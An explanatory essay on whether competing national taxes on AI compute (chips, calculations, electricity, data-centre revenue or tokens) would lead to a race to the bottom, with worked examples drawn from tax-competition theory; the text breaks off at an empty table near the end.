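# Would competing national levies on AI compute cause a race to the bottom?

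## What a compute levy is and why countries might undercut one another

A compute levy is a tax or fee based on the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), the calculations they perform, or the electricity use or revenue of the data centres that house them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how the idea moved within a few years from academic debate over "robot taxes" to bills and budgets. In 2026 Virginia imposed an excise tax on the electricity data centres use, the first of its kind in the United States according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The state also kept a sales-tax exemption that rewards companies for building data centres there. In August the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) set out a federal tax on data-centre revenue.

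If one government puts a levy on compute and its neighbour does not, companies may build their data centres in the neighbouring country. Economists call it tax competition when governments set taxes to attract activity from one another or keep it at home. A race to the bottom is tax competition that drives rates well below what the same governments would choose together, though not necessarily to zero.

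### What compute is and where it sits

Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculation done on those chips. A model is a very large set of numbers, and developers train it by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Training often takes thousands of specialised chips working together in one large data centre. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per request, but the owner of a popular model runs many copies at once. Each request also tends to use more compute than it used to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many developers now have their models do extra calculation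 while working out an answer.

Training a model and running a finished one differ in where the chips can be placed. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, and long links slow them down, so they usually sit close together. The site can be remote, since no customer is waiting for a response. Copies of a finished model can run far apart, so an operator can spread them over several countries, although users far from the nearest copy will experience some delay. Either kind of work can in principle go to any country with enough electricity, cooling and network capacity, and with permission to import the chips.

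In practice, AI compute is located in far fewer places than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and about 15% in China as of March 2025, and *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds over 90% of leading firms' projected capacity in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. These figures could mean that something other than tax keeps compute where it is, in which case a moderate levy would move little of it. But they could also mean that a great deal of compute happens to be in a few places and could be moved elsewhere.

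Customers do not have to be near most of these machines, because they reach them over the internet. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a setting that lets Anthropic's customers restrict the processing of their requests to the United States or leave it "global". OpenAI and Google also offer regional controls. A company that can keep processing inside a region on request can presumably also move it elsewhere.

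Sastry and colleagues list several properties that make compute attractive to regulators, most of which would also make it easier to tax. Large data centres are hard to hide, chips are physical objects that can be withheld, and the quantity of computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. But even a government that can count every chip in a data centre can't control where the owner installs the next one.

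That is why it matters where a levy is charged. Suppose a customer in Greece buys answers from a model running on servers in Virginia. Virginia would collect a location-based levy, which is charged where the servers are, while Greece would collect a use-based levy, which is charged where the customer buys or uses the service. If the operator moves the servers to Brazil, Virginia loses its revenue and Greece's does not change.

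### Five things to tax

A levy's tax base is the thing the government charges it on. The possible bases for a compute levy are easiest to compare using a hypothetical data centre. It holds 10,000 chips, draws 15 megawatts around the clock, and rents out every chip all year at $2 an hour. Each chip averages 400 trillion calculations a second. The companies renting the chips use them to run AI models, and together sell $250 million of output a year.

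| Tax base | Invented rate | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | $500 per chip | $5.0 million |
| Calculations performed | $1 per 10²⁰ calculations | $1.3 million |
| Electricity drawn | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.3 million |
| Data-centre revenue | 2% | $3.5 million |
| Tokens sold | 10% of the customer's bill | $25 million |

The simplest levy is on chips owned, and a few companies would pay most of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A flat charge per chip would encourage owners to buy fewer, more powerful chips, so a careful government would weight each chip by its computing power. Analysts already do this by counting in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Owners would owe the levy whether their chips were busy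 or idle.

Counting calculations ties the levy to work done. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. But as software improves, the same task needs fewer calculations. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that needs half as much calculation to write the code for a website after its maker has tuned it, so the levy on the same website halves. Software is improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. On those figures, a fixed charge per calculation would raise over 40% less from a given amount of agents' work than it had a year before.

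Utilities already meter electricity, which is an advantage for a levy. Faivre and Cen point out that a charge on electricity covers training AI models, running them, and a company's in-house use in its own buildings. It also covers non-AI work in data centres, such as bank records and video streaming, unless the law separates the two, which is hard. A proposal by Senator Mark Warner, analysed by the Tax Foundation, attempts this by counting a building as an "AI data center" if at least 20% of its use is for developing or operating AI. An operator just above that threshold would have a strong reason to rearrange its machines to fall below it.

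A company that rents out its chips records the revenue in its accounts, but a company that trains its own models in its own data centre bills nobody for the computing. The Senate staff therefore propose to estimate "deemed receipts" for the largest operators, based on their costs plus a normal profit margin, and to tax either these or the actual receipts, whichever is greater. The proposed rate is in the low single digits, but the tax can still be heavy because a tax on gross revenue allows no deduction for costs. At a 3% rate, an operator with $100 of revenue and $98 of costs would owe $3, which is more than its $2 profit. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, warns of tax rates above 100% for this kind of levy.

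Tokens are the fragments of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that sellers bill for. Irwin and colleagues would have the customer's country tax a percentage of the bill, adding 10 cents to $1 of tokens. This tax misses training, which produces nothing for sale, and companies that run their own copies of freely available models. A fixed charge per token would have further problems, which *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) takes from the commentator Dave Friedman. Token prices have been falling roughly two-hundredfold a year, so any fixed rate soon becomes too heavy or trivial, and a provider can redefine what counts as a token. A percentage avoids most of these problems, but it makes the token tax a sales tax on AI.

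### Taxing an input or taxing a service

Economists care more about whether a levy falls on production or consumption than about how it counts compute. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) sort the proposals this way in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. A tax on computing hardware is a tax on capital, like a tax on machine tools. A token tax is a tax on consumption if only final consumers pay it. A household that pays for a chatbot is a final consumer, but a drug company that uses the same model to search for new medicines is a producer, so taxing its use raises the cost of developing those medicines.

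Korinek and Lockwood object to taxing AI as an input because of a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. A tax on an input pushes firms away from their cheapest method of production, so the economy makes less from the same resources. Under fairly general conditions, a government can raise the same money without that loss by taxing final goods instead. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want token taxes to exempt business customers, as a value-added tax in effect does, and they treat compute taxes as a fallback for when taxing consumption is difficult.

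The advice changes in a more distant scenario, in which AI systems own most capital and use its output for their own ends. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, and taxing compute would become a main source of revenue. In the simplest model of this scenario, the best annual tax rate on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. The model has only one government and nowhere else for capital to go, so it doesn't show whether a government could keep that rate if a neighbour set a lower one.

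This distinction partly overlaps with the one between location-based and use-based levies. Most taxes on hardware or power are location-based and fall on an input. But Greece could also tax its own companies' purchases of AI services, which would be a use-based levy on an input. It would be hard to escape by moving servers, but it would still be open to the Diamond and Mirrlees objection.

### What governments want the money, or the tax, for

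Fear for the existing tax system drives much of the interest. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, by the reckoning of Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, a version of their work for general readers. If machines take over paid tasks, that revenue shrinks relative to the economy. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from the technical paper for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of national income:

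(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income going to capital and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income responds to tax. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% when α is 0.4 and under 10% when α is 0.9. A compute levy could fill part of the gap, and could pay for retraining or cash transfers to people who lose work.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, doubts there will be a gap. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* calculates that labour's share of income, now around 57%, would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell, whereas it has slipped by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. That is a fair reading of the past, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do nearly all paid work, the case Korinek and Lockwood analyse. Revenue can also keep rising in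 dollars while shrinking as a share of the economy.

Another purpose of a levy is to charge for harm. If an activity imposes costs on people who have no part in it, a tax equal to those costs makes the operator take them into account, an idea that dates to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Faivre and Cen's clearest example is a local one, in which the utility AEP Ohio told households in 2025 to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills, partly because of demand from data centres. Other harms on their list, such as cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse of powerful models, spread beyond the area around a data centre. Economists call harms or benefits that cross a border spillovers, and these change the theory of tax competition considerably.

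Some supporters want a levy to slow AI down so that workers and governments have time to adjust. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use of compute policy, though not all of them endorse it. To slow AI down, a levy has to be large enough to change investment plans. The Senate staff, who put this year's American data-centre spending at roughly $700 billion, say their low single-digit tax would not end the building boom. A levy on all AI compute would also be poorly targeted. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so most of the levy would fall on other users.

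Paying for oversight takes far less money. The US standards agency NIST has asked for $73 million for its AI work in the 2027 budget, according to Faivre and Cen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If about three quarters of that is in the United States, NIST's request comes to less than $6 a year per H100-equivalent, which is unlikely to make anyone relocate a data centre. The risk of undercutting therefore depends largely on the levy's purpose. It is small for a fee that funds inspectors but serious for a tax meant to slow the industry.

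Faivre and Cen think a data-centre tax has a place, but they warn that it gives companies a reason to move computation to another state or country. Without coordination, "mobile firms may simply shift where they train and run models". The part of a taxed activity that moves abroad instead of stopping is usually called leakage. If a levy removes 20 units of compute from a country and 15 of them reappear elsewhere, leakage is 75%. Faivre and Cen do not estimate leakage for AI, but they see it as a reason to tax consumption, which is harder to relocate, and perhaps to combine several taxes.

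### The case against any compute levy

Most critics begin by arguing that a compute tax is inefficient. Korinek and Lockwood write that taxing compute now would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which the article discloses.) In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht ranks it about as bad as a tax can be by the standard tests of public finance, though he allows that it might suit somebody who wants less AI. *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objects to treating computing like cigarettes. The same chips help to find medicines and translate languages, and a tax on all of them discourages the good uses along with the bad.

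ITIF also argues that an American levy would send investment to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without changing the worldwide pace of AI. This conflicts with its other complaint, that a levy would slow the productivity gains from AI. If the data centres merely moved, American firms could keep buying the same services over the internet at nearly the same price and would lose little productivity. For a levy to make AI more expensive and scarcer, it would have to eliminate a good part of the compute rather than move it abroad. Both effects could partly occur, but the more of the compute that moves, the less productivity American firms would lose.

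The efficiency objection applies more narrowly than its wording suggests. Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they consider taxes only as a way to raise revenue, and leave aside their use against social harms and existential risks. Their own summary of standard tax theory recommends taxing activities that harm others, because doing so can make the economy more efficient. A tax on the smoke from steelworks might have been a good idea even though a tax on steel was a bad one. A defender of compute levies has to show that compute tracks the harm closely enough. Electricity use tracks strain on a local grid well. But compute is at best a rough proxy for the danger that a powerful model poses, so Reason Foundation's complaint about the good uses still largely applies there.

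### The race to the bottom as a chain of claims

Warnings about undercutting usually combine four successive claims into a single prediction, and evidence could count against any of the four.

1. Compute moves. A levy in one country leads companies to build, train or run models in another. If power, chips, skilled staff or security rules decide where data centres go, a levy of a few per cent will move little.
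2. Governments value hosting compute. They want the investment, the tax receipts, the jobs or the control enough to give up levy revenue for them. A government whose voters resent data centres may be glad to see them leave.
3. Governments respond to one another's rates. When one cuts its levy or offers an exemption, others follow. Similar rates in neighbouring countries do not prove this, since neighbours may face the same lobbying or the same shortage of electricity.
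4. The resulting rates are too low. Here the comparison is with the rates that the same governments would pick if they decided together. Falling rates alone do not establish it, because a levy may have started too high, or may have had no good purpose to begin with.

The argument fails if any one of these fails, and the published positions disagree about the first. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, base their case on capital in general, which moves far more easily than workers do, and expect tax havens to flourish unless countries cooperate. The Senate staff leave open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, and suggest that the American lead in infrastructure and barriers unrelated to tax may keep companies from leaving. ITIF assumes they would leave. None of the three estimates how much compute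 a levy of a given size would move.

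## The theory of competing taxes on mobile capital

Economists studied taxes on capital that can move long before anyone proposed taxing AI chips. In 1972 Wallace Oates described informally how local officials who fear losing investment hold down taxes, and with them the services that taxes pay for. When every town does this, none gains an advantage, and all end up with poorer services than they wanted. Formal models followed in the mid-1980s. *Theories of Tax Competition*, Wilson's survey of the field, takes as standard the model in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (1986), which they built to study American property taxes. Wilson published a more complicated version the same year.

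### The standard model

The model has many identical places, which could be towns or countries. Each has something that can't move, such as land or labour. Capital can move freely between places, and its total amount is fixed. Each extra unit of capital in one place earns less than the one before, because it has less land or labour to work with.

Owners move their capital to wherever it earns the most after tax, until the after-tax return is the same everywhere. If one government raises its tax, capital there earns less after tax and some of it leaves. The remaining capital is scarcer, so it earns more before tax, and the outflow stops once after-tax returns are equal again. Other governments can then tax the capital that left. The government that raised its tax considers the capital it loses but not the revenue its neighbours gain, so it sets its tax too low.

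Zodrow and Mieszkowski derive the point at which a government stops. It is where one more dollar of public services is worth this many dollars to residents:

1 / (1 − Tφ/K)

T is the tax per unit of capital, K is the number of units the place hosts, and φ is the number of units that leave when the tax rises by one. If no capital leaves, φ is zero and the government keeps raising money for services until the last dollar spent is worth a dollar to residents. If K is 20, φ is 1 and T is 10, the formula gives 2, so the government does not fund services that residents value at up to twice their cost. If all governments raised the tax together, capital could not avoid it by moving, and residents everywhere would be better off.

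Devereux and Loretz (2012) say in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?* that these many-country models predict a tax rate of zero, and that the data clearly do not support this prediction. But Zodrow and Mieszkowski get a zero rate only when the government can use a head tax, a fixed sum per resident that drives nothing away. A government without such a tax still taxes capital, but less than it should. A good consumption tax also drives little capital away, which fits Korinek and Lockwood's view of compute taxes as a fallback.

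### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how far rates might fall. A unit of compute is one data centre of a given size, and returns and levies are in millions of dollars a year per unit. The world has an average of 20 units per country. Operators take the cheapest power and the best sites first, so the last unit in a country earns 100 minus the number of units there. If the units are spread evenly, the last one in each country earns 80 before tax. In this example, governments care only about revenue.

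Take two countries, and suppose one charges 10 more than the other. Owners will accept that only if compute earns 10 more before tax in the dearer country. Moving 5 units does it, since the return rises by 5 in the country they leave and falls by 5 in the country they enter. So a country hosts

20 − (own rate − rival's rate)/2

units, and its revenue is its rate multiplied by that number. Revenue is zero if the country charges nothing. It is also zero if the country charges 40 more than its rival, because all 20 units have then gone. The curve between those two points is a parabola, which peaks halfway, so the best rate is

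(40 + rival's rate)/2.

Economists call this the best reply. If the rival charges 40, the best reply is also 40, so 40 is the equilibrium levy and neither government gains by changing its rate alone. Each country hosts 20 units and collects 800. If one country raised its levy to 50 it would host 15 units, and if it cut its levy to 30 it would host 25, but in either case it would collect only 750. The increase to 50 would also move 5 units to the other country, which would then collect 1,000. Together the two countries would collect 150 more, although the one that raised its rate would collect 50 less.

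Acting together, the two governments could charge up to 80, at which point the owners of the chips earn nothing and each government collects 1,600. But either government could raise more by breaking the agreement. Its best reply to 80 is 60, which attracts 30 units and raises 1,800, while the country still charging 80 keeps 10 units and raises 800. That country's best reply is then 50. The next replies are 45 and 42.5, each closing half of the remaining distance to 40.

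Competition lowers levies further when there are more countries. Compute that leaves one of ten countries spreads over the other nine and hardly lowers returns in any of them, so more of it leaves. Raising the levy by one point drives out nine tenths of a unit when there are ten countries, compared with half a unit when there are two. With N countries, the equilibrium levy is 20N/(N − 1).

| Number of competing countries | Levy per unit | Revenue per country | Left for chip owners, per unit |
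|---|---|---|---|
| None (all act together) | 80 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 800 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 600 | 50 |
| 10 | About 22 | About 444 | About 58 |
| Very many | Close to 20 | Close to 400 | Close to 60 |

The first rival lowers the levy the most, from 80 to 40. Further rivals, however many, cannot push it below 20. Wilson reports the same pattern from more general models, in which rates rise as the number of competing regions falls. AI compute is concentrated in a few countries, which should therefore help to keep levies up, provided that countries with little compute are not credible alternatives.

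The result depends heavily on how quickly good sites run out. Suppose each extra unit lowered the return by 0.1 instead of 1, because every country had plenty of power and land. A small gap between rates would then move a lot of compute. The two-country equilibrium rate would be 4, while the governments acting together could charge up to 98. The example can therefore produce a mild race or a ruinous one, and only measurements of how compute responds to tax can show which is closer to the truth. It also holds the world's compute fixed, although a levy might well stop some data centres from being built.

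### How governments answer one another

In the example, a government lowers its rate by half a point for every point its rival cuts. In most of the models that Devereux and Loretz survey, a government's best response to a rival's tax cut is likewise to cut its own rate. Researchers try to test this prediction most often, for instance with the taxes of American states.

A government that needs a fixed sum may instead raise its rate when a neighbour cuts. Suppose two countries each charge 20 and collect 400, which pays for a programme that neither can drop. If one cuts its rate to 18, the other loses a unit of compute and has to raise its rate to about 22.6 to collect 400 again. Devereux and Loretz cite models in which governments respond this way, so a country that does not follow a neighbour's cut may still be affected by the competition. Rates can also move together when no capital is moving.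 In one theory they describe, voters judge their own politicians by comparing taxes with those next door, so a cut in one place puts pressure on politicians in the other.

Timing also changes the outcome. If one government in the example could commit to its levy first, it would choose 60, knowing that the other would respond with 50. It would collect 900 and the follower 1,250, both more than the 800 each collects when they choose at the same time. The United States, which hosts far more AI compute than any other country, is the obvious candidate to go first, though it would have to accept that the followers gained more.

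In the example, compute moves a little at a time, but a large data centre is a single project that goes to one place or another. Devereux and Loretz describe a model by Haufler and Wooton in which two identical countries compete for one company. Whichever country charges slightly less gets the whole investment, so the tax rate falls to zero. But when Ferrett and Wooton modelled two companies instead of one, both countries could keep a positive tax. A handful of companies own most AI compute, so the real case is somewhere near these two models. Competition for a single huge campus could be fiercer than competition over the general level of a levy.

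### Why small countries undercut large ones

Wilson and Sam Bucovetsky showed separately in 1991 that the smaller of two countries sets the lower tax. When a large country raises its rate, it pushes out so much capital that returns fall everywhere, which limits how much more leaves. A small country lacks this protection, and it also has more reason to cut its rate, because it gives up revenue on only a small base at home and can attract a great deal of capital from abroad.

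Suppose the large country in the example is four times the size of the small one, so that at equal rates it would host 80 units and the small country 20. The equilibrium levies are then 75 in the large country and 50 in the small one. The small country hosts 40 units, twice its share by size, and collects 2,000, while the large country collects 4,500. If both had agreed to charge 80, the small country would have collected only 1,600 and the large country 6,400.

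So the small country is better off with tax competition than with cooperation, even though the two countries together lose 1,500. Wilson (1991) proved a similar result for residents' welfare when the countries differ enough in size. He contrasts it with tariff wars, where a sufficiently large country tends to win. A country that hopes to become a data-centre hub may therefore reject a common levy, even if it would raise the most money in total, unless the larger countries share some of the proceeds.

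Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen reached the same ranking in 1993 with shoppers in place of capital. In their model, two countries differ in population, and people shop across the border if the tax saving covers the cost of the trip. The more populous country always sets the higher rate. *Sensitivity versus size* (Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan, 2025) shows that this ranking depends on there being only two competitors, or on people being spread evenly. Massachusetts has more people than Connecticut or Rhode Island, but its borders with both are crowded, while the border between the two smaller states is mostly farmland. Massachusetts therefore has more shoppers to win by cutting its tax. In the paper's data on American counties, the county with the highest tax among its neighbours was also the most populous in only 16% of cases.

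They extend the argument to capital, where the cost of moving a business replaces the distance to the border. A small country full of data centres that would be expensive to move could then set a higher levy than a large country whose operators were about to choose a site anyway. The share of a country's compute that is close to leaving is a better guide than its size to whether it will undercut others.

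Even otherwise identical countries might settle on different levies. In another of Wilson's models, from 1987, identical regions divide into two groups. One group taxes lightly, attracts capital-intensive industries and has high wages, but provides few public services. The other taxes more, hosts less capital and provides better services. Residents are equally well off in both groups, so neither group wants to change places. A world with a few low-levy compute hosts and many countries that tax more would fit this pattern, and the gap between their rates could be a result of tax competition.

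### Clusters that can be taxed

All of this assumes that a unit of capital earns less where there is already a lot of it. In some industries it earns more, because firms benefit from being near suppliers, customers and skilled people. Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, show that a government can tax part of this benefit where firms have clustered without driving them away.

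Suppose firms earn 25% more before tax inside the cluster than they would outside it, and the cluster's government takes 40%. A firm then keeps 60% of 1.25, or 0.75, for every dollar it could earn before tax elsewhere, so a rival government would have to charge less than 25% to attract it. In the model, the host government moves first and sets its tax just low enough that the rival would not find it worthwhile to cut its own tax far enough to attract the cluster, much as a monopolist keeps its price just low enough to keep competitors out. If the host sets its tax too high and the firms leave, the advantage goes with them, and returning to the old rate may not bring them back.

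The European history they look at fits this better than it fits a simple race. The gap between corporate taxes in the rich core (Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries) and in the poorer members widened until the mid-1980s, while the European economy was integrating. Their measure of taxes, corporate tax revenue divided by GDP, is crude, as they acknowledge. *Race to the top or race to the bottom?* (López-Rodríguez, Martínez-López and Pociña-Sánchez, 2022) provides more direct evidence from business tax rates in Spanish municipalities from 2005 to 2017. It found signs that local governments tax the profits of clusters, but only where the municipality is big enough.

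Baldwin and Krugman's model is hard to apply to Northern Virginia because the cluster's advantage in the model comes from the cost of shipping goods. When shipping is very expensive, firms have to produce in every market, so clusters can't form. When it is free, location stops mattering and the host government has no extra profit to tax. The taxable profit is greatest between these extremes. AI services travel over the internet at almost no cost, which puts them near the free-shipping extreme, where the host even has to set a lower tax than its rival to keep the industry. A data-centre cluster could still be worth taxing, but for other advantages, such as existing grid connections, fibre links, or technicians who know the work. A grid connection, unlike the benefits of a cluster, remains when neighbouring firms leave, so a government that taxed it too heavily would have a better chance of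 undoing the mistake.

### When lower rates are not too low

In the worked example, competition between two governments cuts each one's revenue from 1,600 to 800, but the world loses no output because all the compute still runs in the same places. The 800 that each government no longer collects goes to the owners of the chips. Whether that is a loss depends on what the governments would have done with the money. People are worse off if it would have paid for schools worth more than they cost, but they may be better off if it would have gone on favours for the governing party's friends.

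The main theoretical case for tax competition, as Baldwin and Krugman note, is that when governments do not aim at their citizens' welfare, competition can bring rates closer to the best level instead of pushing them below it. The argument holds only if a government would waste the *last* dollars it raised and would respond to lost revenue by cutting that waste. It could just as well cut school funding and keep its wasteful spending on favours.

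An older tradition, which began with Charles Tiebout in 1956, is more optimistic. Tiebout imagined many towns competing for residents by offering different combinations of taxes and services, and later economists extended the idea to firms. If each firm pays a tax equal to the cost of the roads, power lines and other services it uses, the outcome is efficient. Wilson points out that, in the standard model, a government whose tax only covers the costs that capital brings is indifferent to whether the last unit of capital stays or leaves, so it has no reason to undercut other governments.

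This limits how far a race to the bottom can lower some compute levies. Suppose every unit in the two-country example costs its host 15 in grid upgrades. The equilibrium levy rises from 40 to 55, because neither government wants to attract compute at a loss. They compete only over the part of the levy above 15. A charge that recovers local costs should therefore survive competition, as long as the government notices the costs and the people who bear them have some influence over it. A charge for harm to other countries is not protected in this way, because the host does not count that harm.

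### Who bears the levy

The company that pays a tax may not be the one that bears its burden. Albrecht argues that when the supply of capital is elastic, meaning that a small change in its return causes a lot of it to enter or leave a country, a tax on it "doesn't stick to capital owners". They can earn as much elsewhere, so they keep capital in the taxing country only if it earns as much after tax as it did before. With less capital there, workers become less productive and their wages fall.

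The example shows this for one small country among very many. With no levies anywhere, compute earns 80 and the country hosts 20 units. The first unit is worth 100 and the last 80, so on average each produces 10 more than its owner has to be paid. That leaves 200 for local workers, landowners and power suppliers. If the country charges a levy of 5, owners can still get 80 abroad, so compute costs 85 there and only 15 units stay. Residents' income from compute falls by 87.5 to 112.5, while the government collects 75. Residents therefore bear the whole levy and lose another 12.5 that nobody receives. A government that valued its residents' incomes and its own revenue equally would not charge the levy.

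If every country charges the same levy and total compute is fixed, the result reverses. Compute still costs 80 wherever it runs, and its owners pay the whole levy. In *The New View of the Property Tax*, Mieszkowski and Zodrow separate these two effects. In the example, the average levy across all countries comes out of the owners' return, and any amount a country charges above that average falls on its own workers and landowners. Albrecht's argument is therefore strongest against a levy that one country imposes alone and weakest against a common levy.

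Large countries fall in between. If one of the two countries charges 5 and the other charges nothing, the owners' return falls by 2.5 in both countries. The taxing country's workers and landowners lose about 47, and its government collects 87.5. If foreigners own all the chips, the country is about 41 better off. If its own residents own half the chips, they lose another 50, and the country is slightly worse off overall. Wilson finds more generally that a country has an extra reason to tax capital if it imports capital and is large enough to affect its price. A large host of foreign-owned data centres might therefore keep its tax in the face of lower rates elsewhere for longer than the United States, whose companies own so much of the equipment.

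Less compute also might not lead to lower wages. The standard model includes only capital and labour, and in it more capital always makes workers more productive. But compute that replaces workers and competes with them for land or energy could lower their wages. If the data centres only move abroad, most firms can keep using the same AI, so wages would fall mainly for the people who would have built, powered and maintained the data centres.

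The argument fails more directly where sites are scarce. Suppose a grid connection makes a data centre at one site worth 30 a year more than anywhere else. The landlord can charge the operator up to 30 in extra rent. After a levy of 20, the operator will pay only 10 extra, but it stays because no other site is better. The landlord bears the levy, and wages and prices do not change. If the lease is already signed, the operator bears the levy until the lease runs out. If the levy exceeds 30, the operator leaves. Local governments that know how much their power connections are worth could take a good part of that value, although it will fall when other places build their own.

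Monopoly profits can also absorb a levy. A company with no close competitor already charges the price that brings in the most profit, and a tax on the profit does not change that price, so the owners pay the tax. But a levy on each chip or kilowatt-hour raises the cost of serving one more customer, and the company will pass some of that on. Monopoly profits can also absorb a tax only if they are tied to the country that imposes it. Keen and Konrad, in *The theory of international tax competition and coordination*, stress that companies can shift profits on paper as well as move equipment, so a tax on profit may be easier to escape than a tax on chips.

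A levy charged where the customer uses the AI avoids much of this problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a levy on the value of AI services recognised in Britain, and a separate tax on profits sent from Britain to foreign owners. Revenue from both stays the same as the simulation moves compute from fully domestic to mostly offshore. This result follows from how the model defines the two taxes, so it isn't evidence that they would be easy to collect. When the model lets companies supply less AI as the levy rises, the levy raises less than it otherwise would, and the shortfall grows with the rate.

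## Theory when harm crosses borders and total compute can change

The standard model assumes that governments want revenue and that the world's supply of capital is fixed. If a levy is instead meant to charge for harm, the case for it depends on whether the compute it discourages at home goes to another country, where it may do the same damage, or never gets built.

### Harm that stays where the compute is

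Wallace Oates returned to tax competition in 1988, when he and Robert Schwab modeled towns competing for mobile capital. The capital pollutes only the town hosting it, and each town can both tax the capital and limit its pollution. Yamagishi (2018) reports in *Transboundary Pollution, Tax Competition, and the Efficiency of Uncoordinated Environmental Regulation* that Oates and Schwab found that towns acting separately choose efficient limits and leave capital untaxed.

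A levy can achieve the same result as a limit, for the same reason that competition doesn't eliminate a charge for grid upgrades. If each town charges a data centre exactly what its noise and water use cost residents, no town gains by undercutting another.

This works if each town is too small to affect what capital earns worldwide and has some other tax to pay for schools and roads. Yamagishi notes that Oates and Schwab also found many cases in which towns set pollution limits too loosely. A single large project can also change the result. *Competition in regional environmental policies when plant locations are endogenous* (Markusen, Morey and Olewiler, 1995) models a company with market power that can run plants in two regions, in one or in neither. When residents dislike the pollution enough, the regions keep raising their taxes until the company builds in neither. When residents mind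 it less, the regions usually undercut each other's taxes. Either outcome is possible for a huge data-centre campus that serves a whole country but bothers only its neighbours.

### Global harm when total compute is fixed

*Think Locally, Act Locally* (Ogawa and Wildasin, 2007; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009) extended the model to harm that crosses borders, such as greenhouse gas emissions. It proved that if the total amount of capital is fixed, the outcome is efficient even though each government ignores the harm to foreigners when setting its levy.

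Let h be the yearly cost that a data centre imposes on the residents of the country that hosts it. A data centre abroad costs the same residents a fraction β of h, where β is zero for purely local harm and one for fully global harm. If a levy pushes a data centre over the border, residents escape h but still suffer βh from its new location. Their government sets the levy equal to the difference:

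h(1 − β)

If β is one half, and h is 10 in one country and 2 in another because residents of the first mind the harm much more, the levies are 5 and 1. Moving a data centre to the second country reduces harm to the first country's residents by 5 and raises harm to the second country's residents by 1, a net gain of 4. The operator saves 4 in levies by moving, so it moves unless the old site earns at least 4 more before tax, which is the efficient choice. People in a third country suffer half of their own h wherever the data centre stands, so the choice of site is not distorted when both governments ignore them.

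When harm is fully global, β is one and every government sets its levy at zero. No one loses, because a data centre does the same harm wherever it is located and may as well be where it earns most. A zero levy therefore does not by itself show a race to the bottom.

The proof takes total compute as given and covers only where it goes. In its model, a levy that every country charged at the same rate would leave the total unchanged, however high the rate. Ogawa and Wildasin suggest applying the result where a national authority caps pollution and sells permits for that amount, while local governments tax or subsidise the use of permits as they like. Competition between the local governments would then distribute the pollution efficiently. By the same logic, if the world had an enforced cap on compute, countries could compete for shares of it without adding to the global harm.

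### When a levy can shrink the total

In *Interjurisdictional Spillovers, Decentralized Policymaking and the Elasticity of Capital Supply*, Eichner and Runkel (2010) kept Ogawa and Wildasin's model but let owners supply less capital when it earns less. For compute, investors would order fewer chips. This change alone makes the equilibrium levy too low whenever some of the harm crosses borders.

Let S′ be the number of extra units that owners in each country supply when the after-tax return rises by one. Let F″ be the change in what the last unit earns when a country hosts one more, which is negative because the best sites go first. When one country raises its levy by one, the world's total capital changes by

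−S′ / (1 − F″S′)

The part played by demand is easier to see after a substitution. Write s for S′ and d for −1/F″, which is the number of units that users in a country give up when compute costs them one more. The fall in the total is then

sd / (s + d)

A levy reduces total compute only if both supply and demand respond to price. If supply does not respond (s is zero), owners accept a lower return and keep every chip running. If demand does not respond (d is zero), users pay the whole levy and order as much compute as before.

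With n identical countries, Eichner and Runkel's equilibrium levy is

h × [(1 − β)(n − 1) − nF″S′] / [(n − 1) − nF″S′]

while the efficient levy equals the harm that one unit does in all countries together:

h × [1 + β(n − 1)]

Suppose the harm is fully global and costs each country 1 per unit of compute, so that h and β are both 1. Let F″ be −1, as in the earlier worked example, and S′ be 1. The equilibrium levy is then n/(2n − 1) and the efficient levy is n. The table shows the resulting rates and how compute changes when one country raises its levy by 1.

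| Case | Leaves the country | Reappears abroad | Fall in world total | Equilibrium levy | Efficient levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
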